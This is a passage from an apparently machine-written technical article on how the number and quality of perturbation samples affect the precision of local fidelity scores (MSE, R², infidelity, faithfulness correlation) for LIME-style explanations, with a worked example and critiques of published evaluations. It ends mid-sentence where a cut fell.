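# How sample count and sample quality affect the reliability of a local explanation's fidelity score

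## What a local fidelity score measures and how it is computed

A local explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves near one particular input. Its fidelity score measures how closely the description matches the model's actual outputs in that region. Developers use the score to judge whether to trust an explanation, and researchers use it to rank explanation methods. The exact score would be an average over every altered version of the input, usually infinitely many, so software estimates it by running the model on a finite sample. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many altered inputs the sample contains, how they are weighted and how evenly they cover the region.

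A bank might feed four numbers about each loan applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments) into a model that returns a probability of default, then refuse anyone above some threshold. If the model is a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees, nobody can tell from its parameters why it returned a given probability, and an outside auditor may not have the parameters. Such a model is a *black-box model*, meaning that people can use it only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

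According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), a creditor in the United States that refuses an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the regulation requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually scored, so a plausible list that misdescribes the model does not meet the requirement.

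To find out what drove the refusal, we can change the application slightly, for example by removing one missed payment or adding $5,000 of income, and see whether the default probability changes. Each altered copy is a *perturbation sample*. With a few thousand of these samples, we can fit a simple formula, called the *surrogate*, that approximates the model for applicants like this one. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the explanation.

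### The LIME procedure

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method of this kind. More than 20,000 papers had cited that paper by January 2025, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). With the LIME software package's documented default settings, the procedure for the loan applicant is roughly as follows.

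1. Draw the perturbation samples, 5,000 of them for tabular data. For each numerical column the software takes a random value from a normal distribution whose spread matches the training data. Unless the user asks otherwise, that distribution centres on the average of the training data and not on the applicant.
2. Send every altered application $z$ to the model and record the output $f(z)$.
3. Give each altered application a weight that falls with its distance from the real one. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $x$ is the real application, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The function $\pi_x$ is the locality kernel.
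4. Fit a linear function $g$ that makes the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ as small as possible. The package uses ridge regression for this, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so 1.5 for four columns. Under the formula in step 3, an altered application at distance 1 then gets a weight of 0.64, one at distance 2 gets 0.17 and one at distance 3 gets 0.02. (The package also cuts numerical columns into quartiles by default, which changes the details of the first and last steps but not the logic.)

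The altered copies drop words from text or grey out patches of images. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly choose how many elements to keep and then which ones.

Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Every extra sample requires another call to the model, so people are tempted to use few samples. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a single image prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

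The output is a short list of features with signed weights. For the loan, it might show that missed payments raise the default probability strongly, debt raises it somewhat and income lowers it. The package also returns the surrogate's $R^2$, which is a fidelity score.

### Four ways to score an explanation

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected 362 publications on metrics for explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Four of the metrics come up often for local explanations like those LIME produces.

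The plainest is the mean squared error between model and surrogate. With samples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ (all equal to 1 if there is no weighting) it is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Mean squared error is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. Its units are the square of the model output's units, so many people report its square root, RMSE. An RMSE of 0.05 on a default probability means that the surrogate is typically off by about five percentage points. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local fidelity with RMSE.

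Weighted $R^2$ compares the surrogate's error with the error of the laziest possible surrogate, a constant equal to the model's weighted average output $\bar f = \sum_i w_i f(z_i)/\sum_i w_i$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate is no better than the constant, and a negative value, which has no lower limit, means it is worse. *s-LIME* (2022) describes $R^2$ as the usual measure for surrogates, and it is still common. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also uses it. $R^2$ depends on how much the model's output varies in the region as well as on the size of the surrogate's errors. For example, a surrogate with an RMSE of 0.01 has an $R^2$ of 0.99 where the model's output has a standard deviation of 0.1, but an $R^2$ of 0 where the standard deviation is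 0.01.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that needs no surrogate, only a vector $\phi$ with one importance value per feature. They draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the change that the importance values predict with the change in the model's output. Infidelity is the mean squared gap:

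$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

If the explanation assigns 0.02 to every thousand dollars of debt, removing five thousand should lower the default probability by 0.10. If the model's output falls by only 0.07, this perturbation contributes a squared error of $0.03^2 = 0.0009$. Infidelity runs from 0 upward, and lower is better. The user chooses the distribution of $I$. Yeh and colleagues list options including replacing features with a fixed baseline value, adding noise to that baseline, and blanking out random squares of an image.

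Infidelity is closely related to the mean squared error. If $\phi$ holds the coefficients of a linear surrogate, then $\phi^\top I$ equals $g(x)-g(x-I)$, and the gap inside the square is the surrogate's error at the altered input minus its error at the original one. A constant offset between surrogate and model therefore does not affect infidelity, though it counts towards the mean squared error. However, a surrogate that is accurate almost everywhere but wrong at $x$ has high infidelity.

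The last of the four is the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They fix a subset size, pick subsets $S$ of the features at random, set the features in $S$ to a baseline value, and correlate the summed importance of those features with the drop in the model's output:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{[S\to\text{baseline}]})\Bigr).$$

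The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Multiplying every importance value by ten leaves it unchanged but makes infidelity much worse. Shanklin and colleagues note that the correlation is defined only if both quantities vary from subset to subset.

These scores can conflict for the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about what faithfulness should mean in a given setting, distinct from errors in measuring an agreed quantity. More samples help only with the measurement errors, not with deciding whether a credit notice should have low infidelity or high correlation.

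### An example with exact answers

With a real black box nobody knows the true score, which makes it hard to see how wrong an estimate is. A small artificial case gets around this. Let the model have two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each running from −1 to 1, and let it compute

$$f(z) = z_1 + z_2^2.$$

The *neighbourhood*, meaning the probability distribution of altered inputs over which one defines fidelity, is uniform on the square. The input to explain sits at the centre, $(0,0)$. The explanation is the linear surrogate

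$$g(z) = z_1 + \tfrac13.$$

No linear surrogate has a lower mean squared error here. Because $z_2^2$ is symmetric about zero, its best linear approximation in $z_2$ is a constant equal to its mean. For $z_2$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, that mean is $\tfrac13$, and the mean of $z_2^4$ is $\tfrac15$.

The surrogate's error at any point is $f(z)-g(z) = z_2^2-\tfrac13$. Squaring and averaging gives the exact mean squared error:

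$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z_2^2-\tfrac13)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[z_2^4] - \tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[z_2^2] + \tfrac19 = \tfrac15-\tfrac29+\tfrac19 = \tfrac{4}{45} \approx 0.0889.$$

The root of that is about 0.298. For $R^2$ one also needs the variance of the model's output. The two inputs are independent, so their contributions add: $z_1$ has variance $\tfrac13$, and $z_2^2$ has the variance $\tfrac{4}{45}$ just computed, which makes $\tfrac{15}{45}+\tfrac{4}{45}=\tfrac{19}{45}$ in total. Hence

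$$R^2 = 1-\frac{4/45}{19/45} = \frac{15}{19} \approx 0.789.$$

This explanation gives zero weight to one of the two features the model uses, yet its $R^2$ is 0.79, which many people would accept.

For the same explanation, with $\phi=(1,0)$ and perturbations uniform over the same square, the infidelity is $\mathbb{E}[z_2^4]=\tfrac15$. This exceeds the mean squared error by $\tfrac19$, the square of the surrogate's error at the centre, where the model gives 0 and the surrogate gives $\tfrac13$. The faithfulness correlation is uninformative here because two features give only two subsets of size one, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1, −1 or undefined.

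### Target value and estimate

The fractions $\tfrac{4}{45}$ and $\tfrac{15}{19}$ are *target values*, the scores that infinitely many samples from the neighbourhood would give. The model, the explanation, the neighbourhood and the choice of score completely determine the target value. An *estimate* is the score computed from the samples actually drawn.

One of the measures that Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* applies to explanations in the form of a rule, such as "more than three missed payments". This measure is the probability, under a stated distribution of inputs, that another input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction. They then consider how to estimate the probability and how many samples the estimate needs.

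Here is an estimate for the running example from four samples.

| $z$ | $f(z)$ | $g(z)$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.360 | 0.533 | 0.0300 |
| (−0.6, −0.5) | −0.350 | −0.267 | 0.0069 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.260 | 1.233 | 0.0007 |
| (−0.3, −0.7) | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.0245 |

The estimated mean squared error is 0.0156, less than a fifth of the true 0.0889, and the estimated $R^2$ is 0.954 instead of 0.789. These gaps come entirely from the sample. All four points have a $z_2$ between 0.4 and 0.7 in absolute value, close to the 0.577 at which the surrogate is exactly correct. None is near the middle of the square, where the squared error is 0.111, or near the two edges where it reaches 0.444. Four uniform draws all fall into that band slightly less than 1% of the time, so this sample makes the surrogate look unusually accurate, but the four rows alone don't show that. The standard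 error is the typical size of such estimation errors over repeated draws.

Four samples is not far below the default in Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, whose *Metrics* documentation page gives 10 perturbations per input for infidelity. Quantus, a library of explanation metrics, defaults to 100 random subsets for the faithfulness correlation. By contrast, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* computes its RMSE on 50,000 generated samples. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of their own criterion may be inaccurate because they look at only some of the subsets. The loan model's four columns give only six subsets of size two, so one could try them all, but 30 columns give about 30 million subsets of size ten.

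Weights complicate the target value slightly. If the samples come from a distribution $q$ and each carries the weight $\pi_x(z)$, then the weighted mean squared error settles, as the sample grows, at

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\pi_x(z)\bigr]}.$$

The sampling distribution and the kernel together define the neighbourhood, so changing either one changes the target value. Changing the kernel width does this even if every sample stays the same. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) point out in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* that local fidelity depends heavily on how one samples the surrounding points, and that there is no canonical way to do it. More samples bring an estimate closer to the target value set by the chosen distribution and kernel, even if that target is the wrong one.

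### Fitting sample and evaluation sample

The surrogate in the running example was derived algebraically, but in practice a surrogate is fitted to data, so samples are used twice. The *fitting sample* is the set of perturbations used to produce the explanation, and the *evaluation sample* is the set used to score it.

The evaluation sample can be the same set used to fit the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write that one can estimate an explanation's faithfulness on the samples used to fit it and show the result to the user. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, takes the $R^2$ of each surrogate on its neighbourhood samples and averages it over the test cases. A score computed on the fitting samples is an *in-sample score*, and one computed on a new, independent draw is a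 *fresh-sample score*.

Step 4 of LIME picks the linear function with the smallest penalised error on the fitting sample. Some of that function's accuracy on the sample may come from chance features that a new sample would not share. Testing it on a new sample requires another round of calls to the model, which is presumably why so many reports skip this test.

Amparore and colleagues observe that the usual local fidelity score may favour LIME over methods with other aims, because it measures exactly what LIME is designed to optimise. This bias comes from the choice of neighbourhood and score, so fresh samples would not remove it, however many were drawn.

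### A stable explanation and an accurate score

Two runs of LIME on the same applicant use different random draws, so their coefficients may differ. For example, income might be the second most important feature in one run and the fourth in the other. Researchers have separate measures for this property, the *stability* of the explanation. Amparore and colleagues repeat the explanation many times and compute the average overlap between the sets of selected features. The energy-systems framework repeats it ten times and takes the variance of the coefficients. Yeh and colleagues instead measure the largest change in the explanation when the input itself changes slightly.

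Stability is no guarantee of fidelity. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme case, an explanation that is the same constant for every input. Nothing could be more stable, and it contains no information about the model. Amparore and colleagues found a milder case in practice. They explained one prediction of a random forest, trained to tell from personality traits whether someone is a frequent user of caffeine, and ran each method 50 times. SHAP, a method that divides the output among the features with a formula from game theory, returned the same explanation every time. Its local fidelity was 0.375. LIME's choice of features shifted between runs, but its local fidelity was 0.762. (Their score is F1, a measure of agreement between two classifiers, with 1 as the maximum.)

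Neither fidelity nor stability indicates whether the 0.375 and the 0.762 are themselves accurate. A perfectly stable explanation can have a badly measured score. For example, the surrogate $z_1+\tfrac13$ never changes, yet four samples put its $R^2$ at 0.954. LIME might also return a different surrogate on each run, and an auditor with enough computing time could still measure each one's score precisely by using a million fresh samples, though the scores would differ.

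The easiest experiment is to rerun the whole procedure and see how much the score changes, but this mixes two sources of variation. The score changes partly because the explanation changes and partly because the score is an estimate. If the explanation is held fixed and only the evaluation sample is redrawn, any remaining change must be measurement error.

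## Why a score from few samples varies from run to run

If an auditor repeatedly scores the same surrogate, $z_1+\tfrac13$ from the running example, on 25 new perturbation samples each time, the mean squared error varies from run to run, even though the target value is always 0.0889. About two thirds of the estimates fall between 0.07 and 0.11, and roughly one in twenty misses the target by more than 0.04.

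### The standard error of an average

Write $\ell_i=(f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2$ for the squared error at the $i$-th sample. With equal weights, the estimate is the plain average of $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$. Each $\ell_i$ has the target value as its expectation, so the average does too, however few samples it contains. If each $\ell_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the draws are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\Bigr)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Var}(\ell_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

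The score is the mean of $n$ independent squared errors, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances add because the errors are independent, and the constant $1/n$ comes out squared, so the variance of the score is $\sigma^2/n$. The standard error is the square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Halving it therefore takes four times as many samples, and gaining a decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many. The formula does not include the number of features, so a model with 400 columns needs no more samples than one with four, unless its squared errors vary more.

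In the running example, $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]=\mathbb{E}[(z_2^2-\tfrac13)^4]=\tfrac{16}{945}$. Subtracting the square of the mean, $(\tfrac{4}{45})^2$, leaves a variance of 0.00903 and a standard deviation of 0.095, slightly more than the mean.

| Samples | Standard error | As a share of the true 0.0889 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.048 | 53% |
| 25 | 0.019 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 3% |
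| 10,000 | 0.00095 | 1% |

Taking the square root to get RMSE roughly halves the percentages, but only because the scale has changed. Infidelity is a little noisier. For the same explanation, its squared gap is $z_2^4$, which has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.267. At Captum's default of 10 perturbations, the standard error is therefore 42% of the true value.

Nobody knows $\sigma$ for a real black box, but the sample's standard deviation $s$ can estimate it, and computing $s/\sqrt n$ requires no further calls to the model. With very few samples this estimate is poor. The unlucky draw of four rows that made the score look good, at 0.0156, also made $s$ too small. Its $s=0.014$ gives a standard error of 0.007, about a seventh of the real one, and the true value lies ten of those standard errors from the estimate.

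### Rare large errors dominate a squared loss

Some explanations need far more samples than the running example for the same precision. With $e=f(z)-g(z)$ for the surrogate's error at a random point, the standard error relative to the target value is

$$\frac{\sigma/\sqrt n}{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^4]}{(\mathbb{E}[e^2])^2}.$$

The ratio $\kappa$ is large when a small part of the neighbourhood accounts for most of the squared error. It is $\tfrac{15}{7}\approx2.1$ in the running example and 3 when the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

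Suppose the loan model jumps at some threshold, and the surrogate is off by 0.02 in 99% of the neighbourhood and by 0.5 in the remaining 1%. The true mean squared error is 0.0029, and 86% of it comes from that 1%. Here $\kappa$ is about 75, so the relative standard error is 86% at 100 samples and still 9% at 10,000.

That still understates the problem, because the estimates don't scatter symmetrically around the true value. In 37% of runs with 100 samples, every sample misses the jump. The estimated RMSE is then 0.020, while the true value is 0.054. All 100 squared errors in such a run are identical, so the computed standard error is zero.

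Squaring the errors causes much of this variation. The mean absolute error of the same surrogate has a relative standard error of 19% at 100 samples, but it measures a different quantity and gives the jump much less weight.

### Ratios and correlations

In $R^2=1-A/B$, the surrogate's mean squared error $A$ and the variance $B$ of the model's output both come from the same finite sample. For small deviations, the relative error of $A/B$ is the relative error of $A$ minus that of $B$, which gives

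$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A/B)}{(A/B)^2}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{A^2}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(B)}{B^2}-\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{AB}.$$

In the running example the three terms are $1.14/n$, $1.21/n$ and $0.48/n$, so the denominator contributes slightly more noise than the numerator. At 25 samples $R^2$ has a standard error of about 0.06. This is small relative to the true value of 0.79, but it is 27% of the 0.21 gap between $R^2$ and 1, which measures the surrogate's failure. On the same samples, the mean squared error has a standard error equal to 21% of its true value.

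$R^2$ is also biased when there are few samples. A denominator that is too small by chance lowers the score more than one that is too large raises it, so in this example the average estimate is about 0.02 too low at 25 samples and about 0.05 too low at 10. This bias shrinks roughly as $1/n$, faster than the standard error, and is negligible by a few hundred samples.

The problem can be worse for forests of decision trees, because their output is constant over whole regions. If the output is constant over 99% of the neighbourhood, then in 37% of runs with 100 samples, every sample has the same output. The denominator of $R^2$ is then zero, so $R^2$ is undefined.

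When both quantities are roughly normal, a correlation score estimated from $n$ subsets has a standard error of about $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt n$, where $\rho$ is the true correlation, so weak correlations are estimated least precisely. Because correlations must lie between −1 and 1, estimates of a $\rho$ close to 1 cluster just below 1 with a tail of lower values, which makes a symmetric error bar misleading. The usual remedy is Fisher's transformation, which builds the interval for $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, where $r$ is the estimated correlation, and converts the ends back to correlations. An estimate of 0.5 then has a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.86 with 10 subsets, and from 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. With 10 subsets, importance values unrelated to the model will score beyond ±0.63 one time in twenty.

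Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) measured this noise in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They used Sensitivity-n, a correlation score of the same form as the faithfulness correlation, computed from 100 random subsets of pixels. They recomputed the score 100 times on each of 256 images and divided the squared mean of the 100 values by their variance to get a signal-to-noise ratio. They did the same with a version that removes whole segments of the image instead of scattered pixels. Removing segments gave a higher ratio on every dataset, and a much higher one on large images (224 by 224 pixels).

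Gevaert and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible subsets, which grows exponentially with image size, so 100 subsets represent the full set less well as images get larger. This can't be the full reason, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and on the spread of what it measures, and hardly at all on the size of the population. A national opinion poll, for example, needs no more respondents in a larger country. A more likely cause is that removing scattered single pixels barely affects the model, which leaves a weak correlation. By the formula above, 100 subsets give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 when $\rho=0.1$ and about 44 when $\rho=0.5$.

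When a score's error bar has no convenient formula, resampling can estimate it. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in the tutorial collection *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, treat any metric from a finite test set as a random variable and recommend recomputing it on several independent sets if there is enough data. If there isn't, the bootstrap draws $n$ items from the existing sample with replacement, recomputes the metric, and repeats. The jackknife leaves out one item at a time and estimates the bias as well as the spread, which is useful for $R^2$. Neither method needs new calls to the model. But resampling can't reveal a region that the sample missed. Every bootstrap copy of the four-row sample has a mean squared error between 0.0007 and 0.0300, so no interval built from those copies can contain the true value of 0.0889.

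### Averages over many explained inputs

Papers that compare explanation methods rarely report the score of one explanation. They explain $N$ inputs, score each with $M$ perturbation samples, and average. The estimate for input $i$ is its target value plus a measurement error. Target values differ between inputs, with variance $\tau^2$. The measurement errors have variance $\sigma^2/M$, taking $\sigma^2$ as the average over inputs. If the inputs and the perturbations are all independent draws, the variance of the overall average is

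$$\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NM}.$$

More inputs shrink both terms, while more perturbations per input shrink only the second. The running example has $\sigma=0.095$, and we assume that target values vary between inputs with a standard deviation of $\tau=0.05$.

| Inputs | Perturbations per input | Model calls for scoring | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0058 |
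| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.0054 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0018 |

With 100 inputs the standard error can never fall below 0.005, even with infinitely many perturbations for each.

Each new input needs its own explanation, which takes some number $c$ of calls, so scoring $N$ inputs with $M$ perturbations each takes $N(c+M)$ calls. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest at $M=(\sigma/\tau)\sqrt c$. If only the scoring calls counted, it would be best to use a single perturbation for each of as many inputs as possible. With LIME's default of 5,000 calls per explanation, the best $M$ in this example is about 134. Using far more perturbations than that wastes calls that could have gone to new inputs.

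*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports this pattern for FID, a score that rates image generators by comparing generated images with real ones. Retraining the same generator changes the score, and so does drawing a new set of images from one trained generator. The median coefficient of variation between trainings was 1.30%. With 10 draws of images per trained generator, the variation between draws added less than 5% to the variance. Even unlimited draws would therefore shorten the error bar by less than 3%, while doubling the number of trained generators would shorten it by 29%.

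The preference for more inputs applies only when the goal is to estimate an average over all the inputs the model might receive. For an average over one fixed test set, the variance is just $\sigma^2/(NM)$, without the $\tau^2/N$ term. For the score of a single explanation, such as one for a particular loan refusal, the variance is $\sigma^2/M$, and scoring other applicants doesn't reduce it.

Averaging over more inputs doesn't remove bias either. If every $R^2$ is computed from 10 samples and is 0.05 too low on average, the mean over a million inputs is also 0.05 too low. And if the software reuses the same random perturbations for every input, for example by resetting the random seed each time, the measurement errors may all be in the same direction, in which case the second term no longer shrinks as $1/N$.

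### Two published convergence checks

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) studies models whose input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An explanation is a subgraph, a small set of edges that supposedly drives the prediction. The paper proposes two scores that involve random draws. The first measures how far the predicted probability falls when a random tenth of the explanation's edges is deleted from the graph. The second measures the fall when the explanation is kept with a random nine tenths of the remaining edges. Both scores are averaged over $M$ draws per graph and then over the graphs.

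Zheng and colleagues tested how large $M$ must be by varying it from 10 to 100 and scoring the known correct explanations ten times at each value. As $M$ grew, the standard deviation of the ten results fell, while their mean stayed level. They concluded that a small number of draws is enough for a precise estimate. At their default of $M = 50$, scoring explanations of one network on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, took 302 seconds, compared with 57 for the older scores, which use no random draws.

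The level mean is weak evidence that a small $M$ is enough, because a plain average has the same expectation at every sample size. Its mean over repeats would be level even if single runs were very inaccurate. Only the standard deviation measures precision, and in this check it describes the average over a dataset. The ten repeats score the same explanations, so their spread captures only the $\sigma^2/(NM)$ term, not the variation between graphs. They support using a small $M$ to compare methods on a fixed dataset, but not to judge the explanation of one molecule.

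Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, face the same sampling problem with metrics that assess an explanation's robustness rather than its fidelity. Some models give exactly the same prediction after certain changes to the input, such as renumbering the atoms of a molecule. The metrics measure how well the explanation respects this symmetry, on a scale from −1 to 1. There can be more than $10^{32}$ renumberings, so Crabbé and van der Schaar average over 50 random ones.

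They plotted each metric against the number of draws, with 95% confidence intervals, for 433 test molecules and for 1,000 three-dimensional shapes. All the curves had settled by 50 draws, which they attribute to the large test sets. They also give a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any independent quantities with a limited range:

$$P(|\text{error}|\ge t)\le 2\exp\bigl(-N M t^2/2\bigr).$$

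With $N=1{,}000$ and $M=50$, the chance of an error above 0.02 is below one in 10,000.

The guarantee depends on the product of $N$ and $M$. For one explanation with 50 draws, the same inequality guarantees only that the error is within 0.38 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread, so the real error would usually be smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller from curves averaged over hundreds of inputs. The bound also assumes that all 50,000 terms are independent, which requires drawing new random symmetries for each input. The formula as printed uses the same 50 for every input, so the guarantee for the average could be as weak as for a single explanation.

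### Sample counts and error bars in recent evaluations

Several evaluations from 2025 use no more samples than these two checks, and some use far fewer. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attribution method and compared it with LIME and SHAP on three datasets. It computed the faithfulness correlation from 100 runs per explanation, but used 10 samples each for monotonicity correlation (another faithfulness score) and three robustness metrics. One of those metrics is the largest change in the explanation over the sampled perturbations, so with 10 draws it can underestimate the true maximum but not overestimate it.

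The results are average ranks without error bars. The best four settings have ranks of 3.39, 3.39, 3.64 and 3.74, and the LIME variants come last at 5.51 to 5.81. The gap between these four settings and LIME is wide enough that sampling noise seems an unlikely cause. We can't tell from ranks alone whether the setting at 3.64 is really better than the one at 3.74.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) varied the number of perturbations from 32 to 256 for three language models. Error measures generally fell with more perturbations, although Claude 2.1 had its lowest weighted squared and absolute errors at 64. Weighted $R^2$, however, was highest at 32 for all three models. The paper treats this as a trade-off and suggests 64 to 128 perturbations as a compromise. In the running example, $R^2$ has a standard error of 0.05 at 32 samples, so modest differences between counts could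 easily be noise. The surrogate was also refitted at each count, so the explanation changed along with the measurement.

Some recent papers report error bars, but these don't all mean the same thing. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for image classifiers, gives 95% bootstrap intervals in its main table, such as 0.492 ± 0.016 for one score on ResNet-18, but that table doesn't include infidelity. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) gives the mean and standard deviation of its faithfulness scores across 500 examples, such as 0.260 ± 0.10.

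The 0.10 in that entry is the spread between examples. Dividing it by $\sqrt{500}$ gives the standard error of the average, about 0.0045. This accounts for both levels of variation, because the spread between scores measured on separate inputs already includes differences in their target values and in their measurement errors. Mistaking the 0.10 for the uncertainty of the average would overstate that uncertainty by a factor of about 22.

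## When the explanation was itself fitted to random samples

So far the surrogate $z_1+\tfrac13$ has stayed fixed while the evaluation sample changed. When LIME fits the coefficients to a random sample, the surrogate changes between runs too.

### Scoring noise and fitting variation

Suppose a program fits a surrogate $g$ to $n$ perturbation samples and then scores it on $m$ fresh ones. Write $T(g)$ for the target value of that surrogate and $\sigma_g^2$ for the variance of its squared error at a single sample. Over reruns of the whole procedure, the law of total variance splits the variance of the estimate $Q$ into two parts:

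$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid g)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid g]\bigr)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2]}{m}+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(T(g)\bigr).$$

The part divided by $m$ is *scoring noise*, the measurement error for a given explanation, averaged over the surrogates that LIME might produce. $\operatorname{Var}(T(g))$ is *fitting variation*, which arises because some fitting samples lead to better surrogates than others. Adding evaluation samples reduces only the scoring noise.

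In the running example, suppose ordinary least squares estimates an intercept and two slopes from uniform draws on the square. With 100 fitting samples, the slope on $z_2$ has a standard error of about 0.065 around its best value of 0, so it might be 0.08 in one run and −0.05 in the next. Someone reading the explanation would notice the change of sign, but the score barely changes, because a slope of 0.08 adds only $0.08^2/3\approx0.002$ to a mean squared error of 0.089.

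This happens because the best linear surrogate minimizes the mean squared error, so a small error in a coefficient raises the score only in proportion to the square of that error. The coefficients' errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the spread they cause in the target value shrinks as $1/n$. The table gives both parts as standard deviations, using large-sample approximations.

| Fitting samples | Evaluation samples | Scoring noise | Fitting variation |
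|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.00095 | 0.011 |

Variation from fitting can be much larger when LIME also selects features. If half the runs select income and have a target value of 0.05, while the other half select debt and have 0.09, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 that no evaluation sample can remove.

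We can measure the two parts for a real model by fitting the surrogate several times and scoring each fit on two independent evaluation samples. A surrogate's two scores have the same target value but independent measurement errors, so their covariance across fits estimates the fitting variation. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the scoring noise. This method doesn't work with in-sample scores, because the same draw determines both the surrogate and its score.

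### How much explanations and scores change between runs

The model and the settings affect how much LIME's explanations change between runs. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several points from an artificial dataset with eight features. The three features LIME selected varied between runs, but the selection hardly varied for a random forest that imitates COMPAS, a score of criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) ran LIME ten times on a borrower from Italian credit data. The explanations agreed under one choice of kernel width and penalty, and differed on every run under another.

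Changing the number of samples can also change the explanation. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) explained text classifiers with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with explanations from the default 5,000. On average, similarity fell 16% to 28.5% short of a perfect match, although neither the text nor the model had changed. Explanations of images can be steadier. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten LIME runs on each of 100 images ranked the ten most important regions with an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings.

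Runs can agree closely even when the surrogate fits poorly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, the coefficients of linear LIME on California housing data had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between runs, but the average $R^2$ was only 0.297. With enough samples, every run finds nearly the same best linear surrogate, even when no linear surrogate fits well. This is a counterexample to *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, which treats agreement between runs as evidence of a good fit.

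Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, study the variation in the score itself. Their framework, FISCAR, treats the fidelity score of one input as a random variable and reruns the explanation to see how widely it spreads. The score depends only on how the explanation ranks the $d$ features:

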